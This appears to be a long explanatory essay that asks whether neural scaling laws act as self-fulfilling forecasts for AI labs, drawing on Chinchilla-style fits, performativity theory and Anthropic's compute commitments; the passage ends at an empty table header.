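# Neural scaling laws as a self-fulfilling plan for AI labs

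## What a scaling law says, and what makes a forecast self-fulfilling

Neural scaling laws describe the measured fall in a neural network's prediction error as its developers use more computation to train it. The fall is regular enough that developers can estimate it in advance from much smaller networks, and AI labs use these curves to plan their next models. This raises a question people have long asked about Moore's law, the forecast that the number of transistors on a chip would double about every two years. Does the trend continue because the technology allows it, or because an industry that expects it to continue keeps paying for it?

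### Models, compute and loss

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters or weights. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or fragment of a word) that could come next. During training, an algorithm compares those probabilities with the token that actually comes next, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable given the same text.

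The size of such a training run depends on the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. Together they roughly determine the compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations in training. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) gives the usual estimate. Passing one token through the network takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Computing the corrections to the parameters takes about four more per parameter. Each token therefore takes roughly 6N operations, and the whole run roughly 6ND. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations.

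Developers call this first stage pretraining. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the model attempts answers or whole tasks and the developers reward the good attempts. People can judge the attempts, or an automatic check can where answers are verifiable, as in mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from work done after pretraining and from letting models compute for longer before they answer, although larger pretraining runs still help. The classic scaling laws for language models describe only pretraining.

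Those laws predict the pretraining loss, which is the model's error on unseen text, averaged over many tokens. The loss on each token is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. That loss is 0.69 when p is one half, 2.3 when p is one tenth, and zero when p is one. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss. A loss of 2 is a perplexity of about 7.4, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. Developers measure the loss on text kept out of the training data because a network might otherwise do well by memorizing, as Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024) explain in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*

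### The curve

*Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (Hestness, Narang and colleagues, 2017), from the Chinese company Baidu, reported the first broad measurement. The team trained networks for translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition on subsets of the same data, each about twice the size of the one before. The experiments used about fifty years of processor time. In all four fields, the error followed a power law in the amount of data, which means that multiplying the data by a fixed factor shrank the error by a fixed factor. Earlier theory had mostly predicted an exponent of −0.5 or −1, but the measured exponents lay between −0.07 and −0.35, so the error fell much more slowly than predicted. The team could not explain these exponents. Better network designs reduced the error at every data size but did not change the exponent.

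Scaling was attractive as a plan from the beginning. The Baidu researchers wrote that advances in design often depend on "unreliable epiphany", whereas collecting data and adding compute are lower-risk work over which a company may have more control.

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI applied the approach to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and found that the loss followed a power law in each of parameters, data and compute, as long as the other factors were not the bottleneck. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Varying the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of forty changed the loss only slightly.

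A later formula puts the pieces together. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their losses with

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here E is the loss that no amount of scaling removes. It should correspond to the entropy of natural text. People can choose what to write next, so even a perfect predictor would often be wrong. The term with N is the loss added because the network is finite, and the term with D is the loss added because it was trained on finite data for a finite time. Researchers estimate A, B, E and the two exponents from training runs.

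Since compute is roughly 6ND, a lab with a fixed budget has to trade N against D. If it picks the split that makes the loss as small as possible, both penalties shrink with compute at the same rate, and the formula reduces to a single curve in compute, C:

$$L(C) = E + \frac{K}{C^{\gamma}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

Subtracting the floor E and taking logarithms gives log(L − E) = log K − γ log C, a straight line with slope −γ. This straight line is why scaling plots look so reassuring. On a logarithmic axis, equal multiples are equally spaced, so the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as the distance from 10 to 100. The line descends steadily even though each tenfold step to the right takes ten times as much compute as the step before it.

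Each equal reduction in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. Kaplan and colleagues, whose version has no E, put the exponent for compute at about 0.05, so doubling the compute lowers the loss by about 3.4 percent. If a model starts at a loss of 3.0, getting down to 2.7 takes about 8 times the compute. The next equal step, to 2.4, takes another factor of about 10, and the step after that, to 2.1, a factor of about 14. Together, the three steps take about 1,250 times the original compute. With a floor above zero, the later steps take even more. Kaplan and colleagues accepted that the curve must flatten somewhere before zero, though they saw no sign of it in their range. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the exponents as diminishing returns, with each doubling of model size or data lowering the loss by only a few percent.

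The word "law" is somewhat too strong. Hestness and colleagues had no theory from which to derive their exponents, and later scaling laws are also curves fitted to finished training runs. Beyond the largest model in the fit, the curve is a forecast. The formula doesn't determine whether anyone will pay for the next tenfold increase in scale.

### Forecasts that change their own object

The idea of a self-fulfilling prophecy comes from the sociologist Robert K. Merton. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) illustrates it with a parable set in 1932, in which a rumor destroys a sound bank. Some depositors hear that the bank is insolvent and queue to withdraw their money. The queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. The rumor was false at first, but the withdrawals it caused made it true. Afterwards, the people who spread it can point to the ruined bank as proof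 that they were right. Merton contrasted the bank with Halley's comet, whose orbit no prediction can influence. In a footnote, he mentions the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behavior in a way that makes the prophecy fail.

Merton's word "false" fits the bank example but doesn't fit some other cases well. For example, a forecast of how much compute AI labs will use in five years is neither true nor false when someone makes it, because the amount is not yet a fact. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (Biggs, 2011) widens the definition to beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if a different belief would have created a different reality. We can apply this test to a teacher who thinks a pupil is gifted and teaches her better, after which the pupil does well. If the pupil would have done badly had the teacher thought her mediocre, the belief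 caused the result. If she would have done well anyway, the belief only reflected her talent.

Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand the process and think their belief merely reflects the facts. He therefore excludes conventions such as driving on the left, because every British driver knows that the only reason to do it is that others do. This condition is too strict for a study of AI labs, where the causal part of Biggs's definition is what matters. A lab director may know that the growth of compute depends on budgets like the lab's own, but the growth would still depend on belief.

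Using a formula can also change what it describes. The best-studied example comes from finance. An option is a contract that gives its holder the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. In the early 1970s Fischer Black, Myron Scholes and Robert C. Merton (the sociologist's son) worked out a formula for what an option should cost. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie used the formula's history to argue that economics affects the economy as well as describing it, in MacKenzie (2006), *Is Economics Performative?*, and in a book of the same year, *An Engine, Not a Camera*. MacKenzie separates several cases. People in a market may simply use a model, or their use of it may make some difference to what happens. In the strong case, which MacKenzie calls "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the market more like the model, while in "counterperformativity" it makes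 the market less like it.

Healy (2006), in an essay on *MacKenzie's engine*, explains how the strong case worked. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical option prices. Traders used the formula to look for pairs of options on the same stock where one was underpriced relative to the other, and their trades closed the gap. Economists who tested the formula were looking for the same gaps, so the traders were helping it pass those tests. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, conclude that option theory succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it, not because it described price patterns that already existed.

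MacKenzie was clear that this has a limit. If an algebra mistake had doubled every price the formula gave, traders who relied on it would have lost money systematically, others would have profited at their expense, and the error could not have lasted. Healy goes further, warning that sociologists will be tempted to take the argument as a debunking, as if theories succeeded only because people put them into practice, when one reason the option formula thrived was that it worked. Anyone who calls scaling laws self-fulfilling faces the same temptation.

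Ortmann, in *But what is 'Performativity of Science'?*, also objects to MacKenzie's categories. Traders are part of the market, so any use of a model by traders already changes the market a little, which makes it hard to distinguish mere use from use that makes a difference. For Ortmann, the interesting cases are those in which a statement affects the thing it refers to in a way that bears on whether the statement is true. Astronomy is Ortmann's contrasting example, since publishing a theory about a star doesn't create one. Whether a scaling law is self-fulfilling in this sense therefore depends largely on what exactly the forecast refers to.

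### Three claims under one name

People who say that scaling works may have any of three things in mind.

- The *scaling relation* is the measured link between compute, model size and data on one side and loss on the other. Train this network on that much text, and the loss will come out close to this value.
- The *compute trend* is the growth over time in the compute that leading labs actually spend on training.
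- The *capability trend* is the growth over time in what the best models can do, as measured by tests.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin explain why loss and capability need separate treatment. They call the claim that loss falls as a power law of compute the "weak scaling hypothesis", and note that experiments could refute it by showing that loss stops falling. Their "strong" hypothesis adds that new abilities appear unexpectedly as loss falls. They argue that no experiment could refute this hypothesis because it does not specify which abilities should appear or when. Some of the apparent jumps may also come from the scoring. They cite work by Schaeffer and colleagues in which sudden gains in arithmetic disappeared when the researchers replaced an all-or-nothing score with one that gives credit for near misses. The capability trend is a more modest claim than the strong hypothesis, since a forecaster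 can extend a trend in test scores without predicting unexpected abilities. But it cannot be derived mathematically from the loss curve, so it needs separate evidence.

Like the orbit of Merton's comet, the scaling relation does not depend on what people believe about it. If every lab director became convinced that scaling had ended, a given network trained on a given body of text would still reach the same loss. Belief matters only indirectly. Confident labs fund research into better methods, which lower the curve, although Hestness and colleagues found that such improvements did not make it steeper. Belief also determines how much of the curve is observed, because the loss at a hundred times today's compute stays unknown until a lab funds the run. But belief does not change the loss that a given run produces. A lab that had believed in too generous an exponent would see a higher loss than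 it predicted, and would learn of its mistake much as traders with a doubled option price would have learned of theirs.

Expectations help produce the compute trend. The trend is a sum of decisions to order chips, build data centers and start training runs, and people make those decisions based on what they expect to get for the money. The capability trend depends on the same decisions, and also on what labs spend on researchers, data and the reinforcement learning stage. If labs expect progress there, they fund the work that produces it. But a forecast of fast growth could also set off so much buying of chips and electricity that prices rose and training grew more slowly than it would have without the forecast, which would be MacKenzie's counterperformative case.

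### When the trend would count as self-fulfilling

The compute trend counts as self-fulfilling only if labs expected more compute to keep producing worthwhile results, spent more for that reason, and their spending produced the growth they expected. Even together, these conditions prove little unless labs would have scaled noticeably less without that belief.

Suppose the returns to scale were so obvious that any competent lab would find them by training a model somewhat larger than its last, and would soon earn back the cost. Belief in scaling would then only reflect an existing opportunity, like a teacher's high opinion of a pupil who would have done well anyway. From outside, this would look the same as a self-fulfilling forecast, with the same confident statements and rising budgets. Biggs stresses that both observers and the people involved find it hard to tell the two apart.

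The answer also depends on what we assume labs would have believed instead. A lab that expected scaling to fail would barely scale at all, so comparing real labs with it makes the test too easy to pass. A fairer comparison is with a lab that has no opinion about the long run and bases each purchase of additional compute only on the measured gains and revenue from the previous one. The belief had little effect if an industry of such labs would have reached the same compute at about the same date, and a large effect if it would have taken years longer or stopped several factors of ten short.

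A trend can pass this test and still end badly. One of Biggs's examples is the investment bubble, in which new investors' money pays the returns of earlier ones, so the belief in high returns is true for a while. Charles Ponzi promised 50 percent in 45 days with no working business behind the promise. Training runs differ from Ponzi's scheme because their technical returns are real. The model's loss falls with more compute, no matter who paid for it or why. But no similar regularity determines how much revenue a given multiple of compute brings in, so labs could fulfill a forecast of rising compute for years and lose money on it.

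Nobody can assign beliefs to AI labs at random, but we can make a rough before-and-after comparison. Kaplan and colleagues published their curves in January 2020, and in May OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as its predecessor. In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called the results momentous but thought the idea behind them was so unpopular that few organizations would change their approach to research, much less start an "arms race". By March 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues wrote that Kaplan's finding had led the field to train larger and larger models in the expectation of better performance. The scaling relation had not changed in those two years, but belief in it had spread. That would happen if belief were driving the compute, but it would also happen if belief were simply catching up with the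 evidence, since GPT-3 had given the other labs a good reason to change their minds.

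## How labs plan training runs from fitted curves

A lab usually knows its compute budget before it knows which model it will train. The number of chips it has, and how many weeks it can use them, determine the number of operations. Hoffmann and colleagues point out that a lab can typically train a model at the largest scale only once. It therefore has to choose the model size and the amount of text in advance. *Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Weng, 2026) treats dividing compute between model size and data as the core purpose of scaling laws.

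### From small runs to a large one

The essay *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026) compares a model's number of parameters to a telescope's aperture, and the amount of training text to its exposure time. A wide aperture with a short exposure can give as sharp an image as a narrow aperture with a long one. The scaling law gives the rate at which parameters and training text can be traded for each other.

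DeepMind's work on its Chinchilla model shows the whole procedure. The lab had already trained Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, using about 5.8 × 10²³ operations. Hoffmann and colleagues asked which model would have been the best use of that amount of compute.

The researchers began with small training runs at nine compute budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget, they trained models of many sizes on as many tokens as the budget allowed, so smaller models got more text than larger ones. When they plotted final loss against model size, each budget produced a U-shaped curve, because the smallest models were too small to make use of their data and the largest had seen too little. The researchers fitted a parabola to each curve to find the model size with the lowest loss.

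Next they plotted the nine best sizes against the nine budgets. On logarithmic axes the points lay close to a straight line with a slope of 0.49, so the best number of parameters grew as C^0.49 and the best number of tokens as C^0.51. Two other methods gave similar slopes. Using the lowest loss that any run had reached at each level of compute gave 0.50, and fitting the formula with E, A and B to all the results at once gave 0.46.

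Then they extended the lines to Gopher's budget, about 190 times the largest of the nine budgets. The methods gave an optimal model size of between 40 and 70 billion parameters for that budget. The team chose 70 billion and trained the model on 1.4 trillion tokens.

Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test with a quarter of the parameters. It scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a collection of exam questions, compared with Gopher's 60.0. The comparison confirmed that a smaller model trained on more text was better at this compute budget, but because DeepMind had only these two large runs, it didn't show exactly where the optimum lay.

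Labs also have to use small runs to choose the settings for the large one. Two important settings are the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the parameters, and the batch size, the amount of text the network processes before each update. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) fitted power laws to the best values of both. Their search for good settings used about as much compute as the scaling experiment.

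A close fit to the small runs is weak evidence that the line will hold further out. *Skaling* (2026) tests the Chinchilla formula on the Farseer collection of runs. The formula fitted them almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.995, yet its error on runs far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside. With a sparser selection of small runs, the error far outside was about four times as large. A revised formula, in which model size and data interact, cut that last error to about a sixth but barely helped when the small runs were plentiful. The valley method may have its own weakness, since *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) cites work by Czech and colleagues on systematic biases from fitting parabolas.

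### What a hundredfold increase buys

Hoffmann and colleagues published the constants of their fit: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28. For a model of Chinchilla's size and data, the formula gives

$$L = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{(7\times10^{10})^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{(1.4\times10^{12})^{0.28}} \approx 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

A lab that multiplies both parameters and tokens by ten uses 100 times the compute. The penalty for finite size falls to 0.038 and the penalty for finite data falls to 0.086, which reduces the predicted loss by 0.12 to about 1.81. Another hundredfold increase in compute lowers it by half as much, to about 1.75.

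These constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from a published chart by reading the position and color of each dot, then fitted the same formula again. DeepMind's confidence intervals had looked suspiciously narrow. They would have required about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. A lead author at DeepMind confirmed that the fitting program had averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the program stopped before finding the best values. The published constants also implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while DeepMind's other two methods, Chinchilla itself and the new fit all point to about 20. The new constants are E = 1.82, A = 482, α = 0.348, B = 2,085 and β = 0.366.

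| Parameters | Tokens | Compute | Loss, Hoffmann and colleagues | Loss, Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 10,000× | 1.75 | 1.85 |

With the corrected constants, the first hundredfold increase lowers the loss by 0.09 instead of 0.12, and the second by 0.04 instead of 0.06. The predicted gain is about a third smaller, although both fits describe much the same small runs.

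The exponents changed in the direction a lab would like. The exponent for compute, γ, rises from 0.154 to 0.178, so halving the part of the loss above the floor takes about 49 times the compute instead of about 91 times. The predicted gain still shrinks because the floor is higher, which leaves less loss to remove. The original formula predicts a loss of 1.814 after the first hundredfold increase in compute, which is below the corrected floor of 1.817, the limit that no amount of compute would get below. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the data can't show which forecast is right at that scale.

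Even rounding can change the forecast noticeably. DeepMind's value for β was 0.2849, but the paper printed 0.28. At 1.4 trillion tokens, that change alone adds about 0.02 to the predicted loss, a sixth of the reduction expected from the first hundredfold increase in compute.

Fitted curves have been more reliable for deciding how to split compute between model size and training data than for forecasting loss. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) reports that the main results hold despite sizable errors in the underlying parameter counts. A lab can therefore be fairly sure how to split its compute budget, but much less sure what the next hundredfold increase in compute will achieve.

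### Forecasts and results

The best-known successful forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. According to OpenAI's March 2023 technical report, the team fitted a power law with a floor to the losses of models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The team made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using partial results from that run, and the final loss was very close to the prediction. Nobody outside OpenAI can redo the calculation because the company withheld the model's size and compute.

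The team also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a thousandth of its compute. The forecasts worked well for most groups of problems, though GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group. Some abilities were harder to forecast. On one test of whether a model judges a decision by its expected value instead of its outcome, earlier models did worse as they got larger, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

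OpenAI still relied on loss for GPT-4.5 two years later, according to *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, Weights & Biases' summary of a discussion among the developers. Public tests leak into training data collected from the web, so the team preferred to measure loss on internal code it had kept out of training. The developers also said that data, rather than compute, now limited their best models. This is a problem for extrapolating the Chinchilla formula, because the last row of the table above requires 140 trillion tokens and the formula assumes that each is new to the model.

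Researchers disagree about how well labs can forecast test scores. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to predict task performance from pretraining loss. According to the essay *Can Humans Reliably Detect Scaling Laws*, they found clean, predictable trends only 39 percent of the time across 46 tasks. The essay questions whether different observers would classify the plots as predictable or unpredictable in the same way. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues at Apple (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, had more success by fitting the logarithm of accuracy directly to the training budget, without using the loss. A simple power law described several popular tests. Their result holds for a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, so it would not apply if a lab changed its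 recipe between the small runs and the large one.

### Curves that level off

The reinforcement learning stage needs a different kind of curve. A model's score there is typically the share of problems it gets right, which can't go above 100 percent. Khatri and colleagues, in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), fitted an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

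R₀ is the score before this stage and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B controls how steeply the score rises. (A and B are unrelated to the constants of the same name in the Chinchilla formula.) Suppose a model starts at 0.20, with a ceiling of 0.61 and B equal to 1. It reaches about 0.41 at C_mid. Ten times that compute raises the score by about 0.17, to 0.57, and another tenfold increase adds only about 0.03, which brings it just under the ceiling.

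Khatri and colleagues measured the ceiling of 0.61 for ScaleRL, their own training recipe, and it was higher than the ceilings of the other recipes they compared. Their study used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, including one run of 100,000 hours that closely followed its predicted curve.

Estimating a recipe's ceiling separately from its speed helps labs plan, because a recipe that improves quickly in a short trial may also stop improving early. A later revision of the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) notes that longer answers and larger batches raise the ceiling but slow the early gains. Model size had the biggest effect. A much larger model matched one with 8 billion parameters after a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute, so pretraining a larger model also makes reinforcement learning more efficient.

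Other teams prefer a simpler formula in which every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the score. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares this formula with a curve that levels off. Both fitted the observed runs with an average R² above 0.99, because the leveling-off typically appears only late in training, beyond most developers' compute budgets. The straight line must eventually fail because no score can exceed 100 percent, but labs can't tell from the early data when that will happen. The same measurements could therefore fit a forecast of steady gains or of a plateau. Forecasts up to twice the observed compute were highly reliable in mathematics and less so in coding and planning. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss, by comparison, covered at least a 10,000-fold increase in compute.

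### A published law that was wrong

We can test whether labs follow the facts or their beliefs about the facts by looking at a case where the two differed, such as the scaling law Kaplan and colleagues published in 2020. They concluded that the best number of parameters grows with compute (C) as C^0.73 and the number of tokens as only C^0.27. A lab with 100 times the compute should then make its model about 29 times larger and train it on 3.5 times as much text. Under the Chinchilla result, the same lab should multiply both by ten.

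The table lists models that labs built before and after the correction. The figures for PaLM and the 405-billion-parameter Llama come from Google's PaLM paper (2022) and Meta's report on its Llama 3 models (2024). The compute column uses the 6ND estimate.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (OpenAI, 2020) | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
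| Gopher (DeepMind, 2021) | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG (Microsoft and Nvidia, 2021) | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| PaLM (Google, 2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind, 2022) | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B (Meta, 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta, 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ |

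The corrected Chinchilla formula implies that a lab could have reached Gopher's loss with about half of Gopher's compute, and Megatron-Turing NLG's loss with about a third of that model's compute.

To find out why the first scaling law was wrong, Porian and colleagues repeated Kaplan's experiment, got an exponent of 0.84 on one of their two datasets, and then removed the errors one at a time.

- Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the compute of the network's last layer, which turns its internal state into probabilities for each possible token. Leaving it out understates the total by roughly 10 percent in the larger models and 90 percent in the smallest. Counting it brought the exponent down to 0.71.
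- Training starts with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises gradually. Kaplan's warmup lasted for about 1.6 billion tokens whatever the size of the model, and some small models needed fewer tokens than that for their whole run. A shorter warmup for smaller models lowered the exponent to 0.60.
- Kaplan's batch size was also the same for nearly all models, so the small ones made only a few hundred updates. After Porian and colleagues tuned the settings for each size, the exponent was 0.50, as in the Chinchilla study.

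All three errors were worst in the smallest models. A distortion at one end of a line changes its slope, and the further a lab extends the line, the larger the resulting prediction error.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Kaplan and colleagues had not counted the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into the numbers the network works with. These can be half the total in a model with around 20 million parameters, but they are a very small share in a very large model. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in Kaplan's size range, also leaving out the embeddings. The simulation gave exponents of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73, even though the formula implied about 0.5.

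A different explanation spread in July 2026. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI塌房！Scaling law原作曝bug，万亿算力全白烧* reports that Diogo Almeida, who had worked on optimizing large models at OpenAI, published an essay attributing the original law to a bug. Almeida pointed out that Kaplan and colleagues planned every run for the same number of tokens, about 130 billion, and lowered the learning rate toward zero by the end. A model stops improving when its learning rate approaches zero, so more data would have looked useless. Hoffmann and colleagues had also suspected the shared schedule.

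But experiments suggest that the learning-rate schedule was not the main cause. When Porian and colleagues matched it to the length of each run, the exponent fell only from 0.60 to 0.57, and they reached 0.50 with a constant learning rate. Pearce and Song also found that the schedule made little difference. A badly matched schedule does raise the loss, so Hoffmann and colleagues found a real flaw, but it explains little of the wrong advice about model size. *Did Scaling Laws Collapse?* (2026) notes that Almeida admitted to missing the problem too and asked only for a corrective note on the original paper.

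The mistake was hard for labs to notice in their own results. Adding parameters lowers the loss even where adding text would lower it more, so each larger model seemed to confirm the plan. A lab that trained one large model never saw the loss of the better model it could have trained with the same compute. Because most large models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, the industry also produced very little evidence about other ratios of text to parameters. The shared belief made the error hard to see for two years, but it did not make larger models the better choice, and DeepMind measured the advantage of more text when it trained Chinchilla.

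### Did the labs follow the law?

Labs might have favored very large models for other reasons. Larger models had been setting records, so labs had reason to want them even without a formula. A parameter count is also easy to advertise, and a lab that enlarges its model while reusing an existing dataset avoids the work of collecting more text.

The models fit Kaplan's exponents only loosely. If Microsoft and Nvidia had used those exponents to scale up GPT-3 to their compute budget, they would have trained about 360 billion parameters on about 390 billion tokens. They chose 530 billion parameters and 270 billion tokens, less text than GPT-3 had. The same calculation for PaLM gives about 800 billion parameters, far more than Google's 540 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues say that many labs followed both Kaplan's paper and GPT-3's training setup, and labs that repeated the figure of 300 billion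 tokens seem more likely to have copied it than calculated it.

Still, the published law probably did influence labs. Porian and colleagues state that it helped determine the size of GPT-3 and several later models, so labs that copied GPT-3 were following the law indirectly. The law also went against the usual practice, since Kaplan and colleagues remarked in 2020 that hardware limits had typically led researchers to train smaller models for longer than was efficient. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei have both credited the scaling laws with the rush to larger systems. Amodei was one of Kaplan's co-authors, so he is well informed but has a stake in the claim.

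Labs' behavior after the correction is better evidence. Pearce and Song describe a shift toward smaller models trained on more data once the Chinchilla paper appeared. If prestige or habit had been the main reason for large models, a new exponent should not have changed much. However, commercial pressure pushed in the same direction, because smaller models cost less to run and labs were starting to serve millions of people. For that reason, labs eventually trained some models on far more data per parameter than the Chinchilla ratio. By the corrected formula, Llama 3 8B would have a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla despite using more training compute, but it needs only about a ninth of the compute to produce each token. For its largest model, Meta used a fitted curve in the older way, to choose the best size for its training budget. It extrapolated from small runs to about 402 billion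 parameters and trained a model with 405 billion.

The episode therefore gives fairly good evidence that a published curve can change how labs divide their compute, but much weaker evidence that it can change how much they buy. Training compute grew about eightfold from GPT-3 to PaLM, while labs were following the wrong ratio, and about fifteenfold from PaLM to the largest Llama, after they had abandoned it. The labs did not buy less compute after learning that they had wasted perhaps half of it.

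## How shared confidence turns into money, chips and data centers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had revenue of $41 million in 2023 and $386 million in 2024. Early in 2025, it was still spending $2.51 on compute for every dollar it earned. Investors made up the difference because they expected later models to be worth far more than existing ones. By October 2026, when it applied to sell shares to the public, Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion, according to Parekh (2026) in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*.

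The process is a loop. A lab shows investors that larger models have performed better and explains what it expects from the next one. Investors commit capital, which the lab uses to sign contracts for computing capacity that mostly doesn't exist yet. Suppliers order chips and build data centers to fulfill those contracts. The new capacity allows a larger training run, and the lab shows the results to investors when it next needs money. At nearly every step, someone must pay before anyone knows how good the next model will be.

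### What lab leaders have said about returns

In a short post from February 2025, *Three Observations*, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman argued for continued investment (Altman, 2025). He wrote first that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it", and that labs can apparently spend any amount of money and keep getting predictable gains. His second observation was that the cost of using a given level of AI falls about tenfold every year, and his third was that the value of steadily rising intelligence grows faster than exponentially. He therefore saw "no reason for exponentially increasing investment to stop in the near future".

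On its own, the first observation is a reason to stop investing at some point. If intelligence grows with the logarithm of resources, every tenfold increase in spending adds the same amount of intelligence, which we can call one unit. Value has to grow at least tenfold with each unit to keep up with spending. If each unit multiplied value only by five, three units would multiply spending by 1,000 and value by 125. Altman's third observation removes this problem, because value that grows faster than exponentially with intelligence will eventually outgrow spending that rises tenfold with each unit.

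Measured loss curves support the first observation, although Altman's "intelligence" is less well defined than loss and has no agreed unit. Investors have to judge the third observation by their own expectations about the future economy.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used a similar rule of thumb in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He supposed that a $1 million model might solve 20 percent of important coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 percent and a $100 million model 60 percent. At that rate, a $10 billion model would solve all of them. The numbers were only an illustration, but an investor can see from them what more money might buy, which is harder to see from an abstract curve.

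Amodei has spoken more cautiously about revenue. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that in December 2025 he told the DealBook Summit, a business conference, that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue that capacity will produce. If it buys too little, customers may go to competitors, and if it buys too much, it may be unable to pay. Amodei said the company therefore plans around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, meaning it expects to do better about nine times in ten. How cautious this is depends on the range of forecasts. Anthropic's revenue grew about ninefold in 2024 and twelvefold in 2025, so even a scenario near the bottom of the range could involve very fast growth.

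Anthropic made a more formal statement in its prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on October 26. Investors can sue a company over misleading statements in a prospectus, so companies use it to list their risks as well as their hopes. Anthropic writes that its models depend on "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). It also tells investors that to meet its commitments, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly", and that it expects revenue growth to slow (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic is therefore telling investors that it may not earn enough to pay for the growing amount of compute it needs.

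### From a contract to a data center

In the November 10 version of the filing, Anthropic reports $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations, mostly for compute and related infrastructure. According to EconoTimes, $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all of the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045. Reporters who read the October version gave totals ranging from $542 billion to about $800 billion, partly because some left out chip leases.

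Three of Anthropic's largest contracts are with cloud companies, which own data centers and rent out their computers. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) adds up the minimum amounts that Anthropic owes whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as the suppliers deliver. The table also includes two other large deals. TPUs are AI chips that Google designs, and Broadcom, a chip company, supplies systems built around them.

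| Supplier | Commitment | What Anthropic gets | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
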